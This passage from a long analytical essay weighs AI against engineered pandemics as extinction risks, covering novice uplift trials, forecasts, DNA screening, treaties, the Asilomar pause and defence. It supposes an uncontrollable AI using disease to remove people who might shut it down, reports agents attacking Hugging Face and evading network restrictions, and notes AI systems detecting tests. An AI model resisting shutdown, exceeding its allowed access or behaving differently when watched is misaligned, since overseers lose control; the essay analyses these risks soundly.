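The first experiments found little or no benefit from using AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment with 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a slight advantage over the internet, too small to distinguish from chance. RAND researchers had teams plan attacks with and without a chatbot and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* still described the available studies as early-stage and often speculative.

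Opinion changed in 2025, when models began to beat specialists at diagnosing failed experiments. Biosecurity researchers had counted on this skill as a barrier because it usually takes years of practice to learn. The non-profit SecureBio tests it with 322 questions on virology. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% in 2026. But novices who could consult a model scored only 28%, apparently because they couldn't get the better answers out of it or didn't recognise them.

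*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial to find out whether high scores lead to laboratory success. The 153 participants came from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading chatbots, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt the tasks without human guidance. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

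Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. This doesn't show that AI reduced the chance of success, since one more success in the AI group would have nearly closed the gap. The uncertainty range runs from AI cutting that chance by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

Because there were so few successes to compare, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to the results of every task. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes no effect, but they estimated an 86% or so probability of some benefit. The clearest gains came early in the work. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and they finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

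Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, and the AI users' opinion of their chatbots fell between the second week and the eighth. Bad advice was part of the problem. Joe Torres, a senior author, told the Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick, plausible answers that were wrong. SecureBio and RAND researchers later reviewed the transcripts and also found frequent errors, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. These errors make the result less reassuring about the future, because a more accurate model could correct them. Better models might not help much if the novices had failed only because they lacked manual skill.

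The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and they switched off the models' safety filters. Nobody had to combine the tasks into one project or hide what they were doing. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks, some training or a few colleagues. The researchers had also planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, far higher than the actual rates, so they probably would not have detected even a doubling of the odds of success.

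Above all, the trial used models from mid-2025, which companies have since replaced several times. One of its researchers, writing for METR (2026), notes that four leading models came out during the trial and recommends repeating such trials about every six months.

### Tests on later models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported larger effects. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for an experiment that recovers a virus. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions as those who had only the internet (uncertainty range 2.8 to 7.9).

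Reading odds as probabilities exaggerates the difference. Suppose that 20% of the internet group had succeeded, which is odds of one to four. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 would give a 54% chance of success, which is 2.7 times as high. That is still a big effect, and the whole range for the odds ratio is well above one, unlike the range in the laboratory trial. But the participants only wrote instructions and didn't carry them out.

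Chan and colleagues cite another experiment done entirely on computers, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post about the same experiment, adds that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so even the assisted novices were usually wrong. These studies fairly consistently show that AI helps a great deal with finding, understanding and writing things, but so far much less with physical work.

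AISI offers one piece of evidence against that pattern. It says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a chatbot, and that those who used it more did better. The chatbot may have helped, or keener participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavy chatbot use and success at growing cells. AISI said it hoped to release more of its results, but until it does, the published trial deserves more weight.

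Developers have set warning levels for their models. Anthropic has separate levels for help with known biological weapons and with novel ones, which roughly match the floor and the ceiling. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model could meaningfully help novices create a known threat. In July 2025 it began treating its ChatGPT Agent as "High" as a precaution, without definite proof that the model had reached that level. Two months earlier, Anthropic had introduced stronger protections for a new Claude model for similar reasons.

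The companies said they could no longer rule out that their models would seriously help novices, which is a weaker claim than saying they had found such help. Written tests had once shown that models were too weak to be dangerous, but models had since passed them, so the tests no longer provided that reassurance. According to Inside Privacy, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI is lowering the barriers to making biological weapons, but that there is substantial uncertainty about the effect on real-world risk.

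### Design tools and the worst possible pathogen

Better chatbots can bring novices closer to what experts already know, while models trained on proteins or DNA could help experts go beyond existing knowledge. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times in September 2026 that chatbots had so far affected biological risk relatively little, but that models built for biology might change this.

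In the most striking result so far, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues report that no published study has shown an AI system designing a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested. They also warn against treating every advance in design as equally large. Predicting a protein's shape, improving an existing protein, writing a genome and producing an organism dangerous to people are separate achievements. A genome can be new without being harmful, and the designed bacteriophages closely resembled natural ones.

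AI design tools could increase the maximum harm an engineered pathogen can do without inventing one from scratch. A model that could predict when improving one trait would damage another would remove some of the trial and error from combining traits. This is why AI's help to experts matters most for extinction risk, even if it involves far fewer people than its help to novices.

Dangerous tools aren't necessarily hard to get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open, so anyone can download and alter them. Chan and colleagues give the number of tools in the assessment as 57, which means only about 13 have high misuse potential, and eight of those are open.

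Almost nobody has measured how much AI would help a skilled team with bad intentions. METR's author explains that experts are harder to recruit than novices, that success is harder to define for original research, and that the experiment itself could produce something dangerous. States may gain the least proportionally, because they already have specialists and laboratories, but a small improvement to a large weapons programme could matter more than a large improvement to an amateur's. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have wanted to weaponise pathogens, and some of the requests seem to have come from state laboratories abroad.

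### Agents in the laboratory

AI agents weaken the distinction between novices and experts because they can operate specialist tools for a novice. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models at RAND. Many picked a suitable tool about 80% of the time when the question simply described a function, but they did worse when the same choice came up inside a realistic project. Most could run the two tools the researchers chose for closer study, but not reliably, and they often failed because they handled data carelessly. Giving them more biological detail didn't consistently help.

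SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares AI agents with biologists who had doctorates and experience in both laboratory work and programming. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures, but their results were more mixed on tasks that required biological creativity. In the same set of tests, *ABC-Bench* (2026), an agent also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly in three trial runs.

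If novices failed in the Boston trial partly because they couldn't judge a chatbot's advice or lacked manual skill, a capable agent with a robot could avoid both problems. But someone would need access to the robot, and three successful runs of one procedure are much less than a complete project. Righetti and colleagues raise a more immediate concern, that agents good at programming could modify or rebuild biological design tools for people who aren't allowed to use the originals. AISI tested this possibility in October 2026.

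### An AI that uses disease

In the fourth route, an AI system that people can't stop spreads a disease to serve its own aims, perhaps by removing the people who might switch it off. In the other three, a person either wants the pandemic or causes it by mistake.

Such a system couldn't catch the disease and would have no citizens to protect, so it would lack the main reason governments have for not building a weapon of this kind. Because it could also adapt to people's defences, it could raise the worst possible harm even further than people using design tools could. But it would face the physical obstacles that RAND's researchers identified, including its dependence on people for maintenance and the difficulty of reaching isolated survivors.

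This route has the least evidence of all. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, published in October 2026, finds no public sign that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one, made a dangerous organism without supervision or released one. The July attack on Hugging Face took place entirely on computers. The case for taking this route seriously rests mainly on the general argument about loss of control, so the probability assigned to it should be no higher than the probability that the argument is right.

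### Small gains over several steps

A 1.4-fold improvement on one task sounds modest, but making a weapon takes more than one task. Suppose a project has five steps, and a novice has a 20% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is

0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.00032,

or about 1 in 3,100. Now suppose AI makes success at every step 1.4 times as likely, which raises 20% to 28%. The chance of completing all five becomes 0.28 multiplied by itself in the same way, or about 0.0017, which is 1 in 580. The whole project is now 5.4 times as likely to succeed (1.4 multiplied by itself five times), although more than 99.8% of attempts still fail.

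| | Each step | All five steps | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 27% |
| With AI | 28% | 0.17% | 1.7% | 82% |

The last two columns show that an AI-assisted success is still unlikely with ten serious attempts, but more likely than not with a thousand. A thousand is far more than history suggests, but AI might increase the number of attempts as well as the success rate, and the two effects multiply. If three times as many people tried and each was 5.4 times as likely to succeed, the expected number of successes would be about 16 times higher.

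This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so that finishing one doesn't change a person's chance of finishing the next. That is probably wrong, because a careful person tends to be careful throughout. At the opposite extreme, one novice in five would be talented enough to complete every step and the rest couldn't complete any. A novice's chance of finishing the project would then be 20%. If AI raised the talented share to 28%, success would become 1.4 times as likely, however many steps there were.

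The trial offers rough evidence on whether the gains from AI multiply across tasks. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains the low completion rate as the product of the chances of success on each task. If the gains from AI also multiplied, a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task would become about 2.9-fold over the three core tasks. The statistical model's estimate for the three together was 1.32-fold, and the upper end of its interval was 2.35. These data therefore show no sign that the gains compounded, though there were few successes.

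AI also doesn't help equally at every step. If it made success 1.4 times as likely at only two of the five steps, for example the two that people can do on a computer, the whole project would be about twice as likely to succeed. But a future model that removed one very hard step could have a larger effect than small improvements to all the others.

### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides the most direct estimates. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% when the institute asked experts to suppose that AI had reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. With safeguards on both AI models and orders of synthetic DNA, it fell back to 0.4%.

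Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach human level on that test until after 2030. TIME reports that SecureBio was already running the test and announced in April 2025 that the best models had passed. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied an annual risk five times what they had thought.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, casts doubt on that reading. They questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before and after showing them the results of the Boston trial. Models had passed the troubleshooting test by then, yet the median forecast for the same kind of epidemic in 2028 was still 0.3%. The two panels differed, and the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, if forecasters had believed in the fivefold increase, the later forecasts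 should have reflected some of it. It seems more likely that forecasters found it easier to imagine a dramatic effect from a hypothetical test score than to believe in one after models had achieved that score.

| Survey | What forecasters assumed or knew | Median risk in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 experts | No particular change in AI | 0.3% |
| | AI matches top virologists at troubleshooting, among other abilities | 1.5% |
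| | The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |
| Later panel | Before the trial results | 0.3% |
| | After the trial results | 0.2% |
| | A repeat finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
| | A repeat finds 50% success | 1.3% |

The panel had expected 12% of novices to finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, which suggests that they had forgotten how hard the work is to learn. After hearing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of an epidemic, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

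Parry and colleagues also found that forecasters expected laboratory success to carry over only partly into epidemics. When forecasters imagined AI making novices five times as likely to finish the tasks, their estimate of the risk only about doubled. That is sensible, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials, secrecy and an organism that spreads, and some human-caused epidemics would begin as accidents in professional laboratories. The forecasters expected 7% of AI users to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the study, rising only to 11% in 2030. Forecasters have underestimated AI often enough that those figures could easily be too low.

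More deadly epidemics would not necessarily raise the risk of extinction in proportion. If most of the extra attackers are novices who copy known diseases, AI could multiply the number of deadly epidemics several times while barely changing the chance that one kills everyone. The extinction-to-catastrophe ratio for engineered disease would then fall, even though the overall danger had grown. If AI mostly helps experts design new diseases, the ratio would rise.

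### Counting the same deaths twice

An epidemic that somebody starts with AI's help belongs to both sides of the comparison, so a forecaster can easily count it twice. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of extinction this century is 3% from AI and 1% from engineered pandemics, and that each figure includes the same 0.5% for pandemics in which AI plays an essential part. Adding 3% and 1% gives 4%, which is too high. To get the chance that at least one of them happens, we have to subtract the shared part once:

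3% + 1% − 0.5% = 3.5%.

The total doesn't depend on which heading the shared 0.5% goes under, but the comparison does.

| Where the shared 0.5% goes | AI | Engineered pandemics | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under both | 3% | 1% | 3 times |
| Under AI only | 3% | 0.5% | 6 times |
| Under pandemics only | 2.5% | 1% | 2.5 times |

AI stays ahead in all three rows because the gap between the two risks is larger than the part they share. With closer figures, the order can depend on where the shared part is counted, so two people who agree about every possible disaster could still publish opposite rankings. Suppose AI is at 2%, engineered pandemics are at 1.5% and the shared part is 1%. If the shared part counts only as AI risk, AI stays at 2% and pandemics fall to 0.5%. If it counts only as pandemic risk, pandemics stay at 1.5% and AI falls to 1%.

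The shared part can't be bigger than the smaller of the two risks. So if both figures include it and one is more than twice the other, counting it under only one risk cannot reverse their order. The main extinction medians from the 2022 tournament meet this condition, since the AI figure was at least three times the pathogen figure in both groups. Among people who also answered the later survey, the specialists' AI figure was only twice the pathogen figure, so counting the shared part once could at most produce a tie. Double counting is therefore a poor explanation for AI ranking first in those forecasts, although it could account for much of its lead.

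Progress in AI can also make the ratio misleading. In the first example, if better models add one percentage point to the shared part, the risk from AI rises from 3% to 4% and the risk from engineered pandemics rises from 1% to 2%. AI caused both increases, but the ratio falls from 3 to 2, which looks like good news about AI.

It is also difficult to decide what counts as shared. By 2028 most people who attempt a biological attack may use a chatbot, as they would a search engine, including those who would have managed without one. AI might then be involved in nearly all of the 1.5% annual risk estimated by the 2025 experts. But they expected a 0.3% risk without AI, so AI would be responsible for only the other 1.2 percentage points.

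## Which danger is easier to prevent?

An engineered pandemic looks easier to prevent than an AI catastrophe, mainly because almost nobody makes money from the activity that would cause one. Governments also have half a century of practice at controlling dangerous biology, and some defences would still work after a release. AI has one large advantage for prevention, which is that only a few companies can build the most capable systems, whereas thousands of laboratories can alter a microbe.

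| | Engineered pandemic | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who could cause it | States, skilled groups and careless laboratories, and perhaps more individuals as AI improves | A handful of developers (loss of control), or anyone who can use a capable model (misuse) |
| What they gain from the risky activity | Scientific credit for risky research, but almost nothing from a release | Revenue, investment and military advantage |
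| Where others can stop it | Research funding, DNA orders, access to laboratories | Chip supply, data centres, decisions to train or release a model |
| How soon trouble shows | Days or weeks after the first infections, if somebody is looking | Within minutes if people are monitoring the system, but perhaps too late if it hides what it is doing |
| What works after failure | Masks, clean air, isolation, drugs and vaccines | Shutdown, disconnection and repair, while people still control the computers |

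### Who gains from taking the risk?

A company that released a pathogen would gain no customers, and a government that did so would endanger its own citizens. Some research on dangerous organisms brings grants, publications and perhaps useful knowledge, but the drug industry doesn't depend on it. Governments can therefore restrict the riskiest work and leave most of biotechnology alone. The few people who want a pandemic for its own sake won't care about profit, but they have to work in secret and without investors.

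Customers pay for AI systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. That ability also creates much of the danger, because the systems that have it would be the hardest for people to control.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $500 billion could delay its next model by a year. The delay would cost it $20 billion and cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Counting only the company's value, the owners gain 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, a quarter of what the delay costs them. For everyone else, that reduction means 82 million fewer expected deaths. If rivals don't delay and the risk falls by only a tenth as much, the owners' gain falls to $500 million.

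The owners would die too, which ought to matter to them more than the share price. But each can reason that somebody else will build the system anyway, and governments can reason the same way about rival states. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it had no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

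Profit pushes AI companies towards some kinds of safety, because few customers want an assistant that steals or lies. That pressure works best on faults that show up in daily use. It does much less to prevent a kind of disaster that has never happened, or to fix a system that behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave.

Commercial pressure exists in biology too. Gammack, who heads a company that sells synthetic DNA, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that checking orders costs money and delays sales, so a supplier that skips the checks may win the business. His industry has asked Congress to make the checks compulsory, which would remove that advantage at little cost to firms that already do them. AI executives have also asked for regulation, but a rule strict enough to prevent loss of control might forbid the product they most want to sell.

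### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and secretly expanded its programme. Talks on a verification system collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

Verification is difficult because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention defines a biological weapon largely by its purpose. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, argues that this lets the ban cover technologies nobody had imagined in the 1970s. But inspectors can't easily prove a purpose, and NTI considers the resulting lack of verification the treaty's critical weakness. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification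 under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) adds that lists of known pathogens and visits to facilities no longer cover the range of possible threats.

In 2022 the member states of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) agreed to discuss verification formally for the first time in 20 years, as UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, explains. Progress has been slow. After its August 2026 session, the working group had five days of negotiation left to finish recommendations in seven areas, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). States still disagreed about when a country may refuse to export biological materials and equipment. A review conference will consider the recommendations in 2027.

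Still, the treaty has made biological weapons something that governments deny having. No comparable treaty forbids building an AI system that people couldn't control, and states haven't agreed on where the limit would be. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls even the narrower idea of an agreement against using AI to make biological weapons "disconnected from reality". If he is right, a general limit on AI will be even harder to agree on, because nearly every state has already renounced biological weapons.

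An AI treaty might be easier to verify than a biological weapons treaty. Training a leading model takes a data centre with tens of thousands of specialised chips and enough power for a city, which is much harder to hide than a small laboratory. Inspectors could find the data centre, but they would also have to work out what the computers were doing.

### Checking orders for DNA

Many projects to engineer a pathogen would need synthetic DNA, so the companies that sell it can act as gatekeepers. Before filling an order, a careful supplier compares the sequence with those of known dangers and checks who the customer is. Suppliers began doing this voluntarily after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the American system since then as a series of reactions to events.

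The White House issued stricter DNA screening rules on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Suppliers must check their customers, screen all but the shortest orders with approved software, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratory machines that print DNA must block jobs that the software hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

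The current federal policy doesn't cover laboratories, companies or individuals who use private money. A later president could also revise it, because Congress hasn't made it law. Two bills in Congress would go further. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) says that the Senate version would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules even without a treaty, so that they can keep selling to American customers.

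AI has made the screening less reliable. In 2025 researchers showed that AI tools could redesign the sequences of dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening software missed them. They predicted that the redesigned proteins would still work but didn't make any. After an update, the software caught most of the sequences that were most likely to be dangerous. This is encouraging, but defenders would need to find each new weakness before an attacker used it.

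Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, are more worried, although their organisation, Sentinel Bio, funds this kind of screening. They say newer laboratory methods mean that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough, and that AI agents may defeat many current checks unless suppliers improve them. By 2030 they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. As far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing laboratory machines that print DNA.

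### Research that people agree not to do

Mirror life is the clearest case for stopping a danger before it exists. No company sells mirror bacteria and no patient is waiting for them. Scientists can still study mirror-image molecules, some of which may be useful as medicines, without building a living cell. In 2024, researchers warned of the danger and asked funders not to support attempts to create a mirror cell, and some of them gave up their own goal of making one. The incentives are about as favourable as they can be, but a voluntary agreement still depends on every capable laboratory respecting it for decades.

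Experiments that make existing pathogens more dangerous are harder to ban, because some scientists think this work helps prepare for natural outbreaks. A July 2026 White House policy prohibits federal funding for the riskiest of these experiments. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) reports that the policy applies to any organism, whereas earlier rules relied mainly on lists. Some borderline work may continue after an independent review.

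The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) identifies two large gaps. Purely computational research, including work on models that might design new organisms, remains legal unless it involves a country or institution of concern. The United States also has no single law on laboratory safety and security, and the only enforceable legal penalties come from a programme that covers a list of organisms and toxins.

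### If prevention fails

A respiratory disease has to travel through the air, whoever designed it. Masks, ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light can therefore reduce its spread before anyone has identified it. They needn't be perfect. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and that a mask halves both what a sick person gives off and what a healthy person breathes in. If everyone wears one, the average becomes

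3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75,

and the outbreak shrinks, because each case leads to less than one new case. Real people take masks off to eat and sleep, so the benefit would be smaller. Masks would also do little against mirror bacteria in soil and food.

Drugs and vaccines take longer. Governments aim to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Coller warns in *We Aren't Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats* that this may be too slow for a designed pathogen, because it might not be detected until people are already ill. If cases doubled every five days, ten unnoticed infections would become about ten million in 100 days. In practice, growth would slow as people began to avoid each other.

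These defences need money and attention long before an emergency, and governments have been inconsistent about both. In September 2026, World Health Organization member states were still negotiating how to share pathogen samples and the vaccines developed from them under their new pandemic agreement, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026). UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that about 30 biosecurity specialists worked in the White House at the end of Joe Biden's presidency, but only a handful did in August 2026, some of them part-time or on loan.

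People could respond to a dangerous AI system by shutting it down, disconnecting networks and restoring damaged computers from backups. Making sure hospitals and power stations can run without AI would help with almost any kind of AI failure, just as clean air helps with almost any respiratory disease. But a successful AI takeover, unlike a pandemic, would not leave people in charge of the recovery.

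### Chips, laws and promises

AI developers depend on an unusually narrow supply chain, more concentrated than any in biology. Nvidia designs most of the chips they use, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest features. A few governments acting together could therefore slow AI development everywhere, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022.

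This advantage may not last. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, after four years, matching a model's performance would take 1/64 of the original computing power. Controlling the chip supply also does little to stop people from using a model that has been published or stolen, since running a copy takes far less hardware than training the original.

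The European Union has the strongest legal powers over AI developers. Its AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect their systems from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, order its developer to withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

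The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. After six halvings, an equally capable model would need only about 1.6 × 10²³, so the Commission will have to keep revising the threshold or use its power to designate models individually. The law excludes military systems, and it is weakest on models that an American company uses only in its own laboratory. That last gap is important because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

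The US Congress has passed no broad AI law, so states have acted first. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws make it harder for a company to hide a problem, but neither requires a company to get a government licence before training a more capable model. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for companies that spend billions on computing.

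On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. An external auditor could be a real improvement on a company checking its own work, but the accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore an unwelcome finding without breaking the law.

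The developers' pauses are better evidence that they can stop. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company suspended part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after another agent evaded its network restrictions, OpenAI paused training and other work in which its most capable models used outside tools. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

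These decisions cost money and delayed products, but they came after something had gone wrong, and each company decided for itself when to resume. A pause of a few weeks is long enough to repair a faulty test environment but not to learn how to determine a system's aims. A longer pause by one company would give its competitors time to overtake it.

### The Asilomar precedent

Scientists once stopped a promising line of research together, before any accident had happened. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to modify a human gut bacterium by adding DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment.

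In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. The pause was voluntary, and nobody is known to have broken it. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next.

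The participants agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the lab. They thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do with the precautions then available. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into detailed rules for the research it funded.

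Scientists then tested the fears and found that the standard laboratory bacterium was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ, and that tumour-virus DNA was generally less dangerous inside bacteria than as part of the virus. The institutes relaxed the rules from the end of the decade. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed no special approval, and patients were using human insulin from altered bacteria. Nobody has traced an outbreak to this research.

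Supporters of a pause on AI can learn from this history. Experts noticed a possible danger early, stopped without waiting for proof, and relaxed the restrictions as evidence came in. The delay did no lasting harm to biology and may have helped the public trust it. Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on those that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter collected thousands of signatures, but no leading developer stopped.

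Money is one reason for the different outcome. In 1974 the researchers worked mostly at universities, and no industry yet depended on recombinant DNA. Genentech, the first big company to use it, was founded in 1976. In AI, corporate researchers have dominated the field for years. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists and the public should agree on rules early, because it would be too late once corporate researchers dominated a field.

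The biologists could also test their fears safely by giving altered bacteria to mice and measuring what happened. Good behaviour by an AI system in a test is weaker evidence of safety, because the system may have detected that it was being tested. Weakened bacteria were just as useful for most experiments, but an AI system cut off from the internet and other tools would lose much of its commercial value.

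Asilomar's good outcome is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared and the precautions may have prevented nothing. Asilomar shows that competitors can agree to a short pause on a narrow set of experiments, but not that they would keep to a long one if the danger proved real and new evidence never justified lifting it. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, and Soviet scientists later used the new methods in their secret weapons programme.

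### Does AI help defenders as much as attackers?

In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) added AI to the fifteen technologies that the Commission, a privately funded group of former American officials, wants developed against biological threats. The Commission thinks AI could become either a powerful tool for defence or the most dangerous addition to an attacker's. It wants the government to pay for AI that can:

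- spot unusual patterns of illness in people, animals and plants;
- speed up the design of tests, drugs and vaccines;
- help investigators work out whether an outbreak was natural and which laboratory it came from;
- improve the screening of DNA orders.

Pentagon specialists are already using AI to examine billions of possible changes to antibodies to prepare for new forms of coronavirus, according to UNN's account of the Washington Post report. Defenders also have advantages that a terrorist lacks, such as legal laboratories, large budgets and early access to the best models.

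But the Commission describes what AI could do for defence and doesn't measure whether the benefits would match the added danger. In 2020 scientists designed a Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, as Coller notes, but the first doses weren't ready until the end of the year. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only those few days. Trials and manufacturing took most of the time, and distribution took even longer. Attackers also face a physical bottleneck, because they must make the organism work in a laboratory, but they need to succeed only once and don't have to treat billions of people.

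Tracing an outbreak to its source might deter a government that fears retaliation, but not somebody who hoped to die with everyone else. AI companies could also add hidden marks to the sequences their tools design, but an attacker could choose a tool that doesn't add them. The Commission itself warns that people can download open models, alter them and run them without any company watching.

RAND (2026) recommends nine overlapping protections. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands the screening of materials and customers. Three aim to deter attacks through early warning, attribution and a fast response, and two detect misuse as it happens. A lone amateur might give up if he can't get materials, but a state can work around that obstacle, though it has to fear being caught. Several of the protections would be much less effective if the United States acted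 alone.

AI's best contribution to defence may be earlier detection, which depends more on data and computing than vaccine production does. In the example where cases double every five days, detecting the outbreak 15 days sooner would cut infections on any later date by seven-eighths. Designing the vaccine overnight instead of in five days would save at most one doubling.

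## Does AI deserve the more pessimistic forecast?

News reports in the second week of September 2026 carried two very different answers to this question. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*, quote the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who compared an AI that escapes from a laboratory and kills millions with a virus that does the same and called it "no contest. The worry is the virus."

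Hubinger was talking about extinction and Etzioni about millions of deaths, so their remarks don't strictly contradict each other. Someone could expect a virus to kill millions first and still think AI is more likely to kill everyone, as participants in the 2008 Oxford poll did.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that people who warn about AI rarely say precisely what the hazard is. Several of the disputes arise from this vagueness. A more pessimistic forecast could mean that a catastrophe is more probable, more lethal once begun, or harder to prevent, and most of the arguments support only one or two of these claims.

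### An opponent that plans

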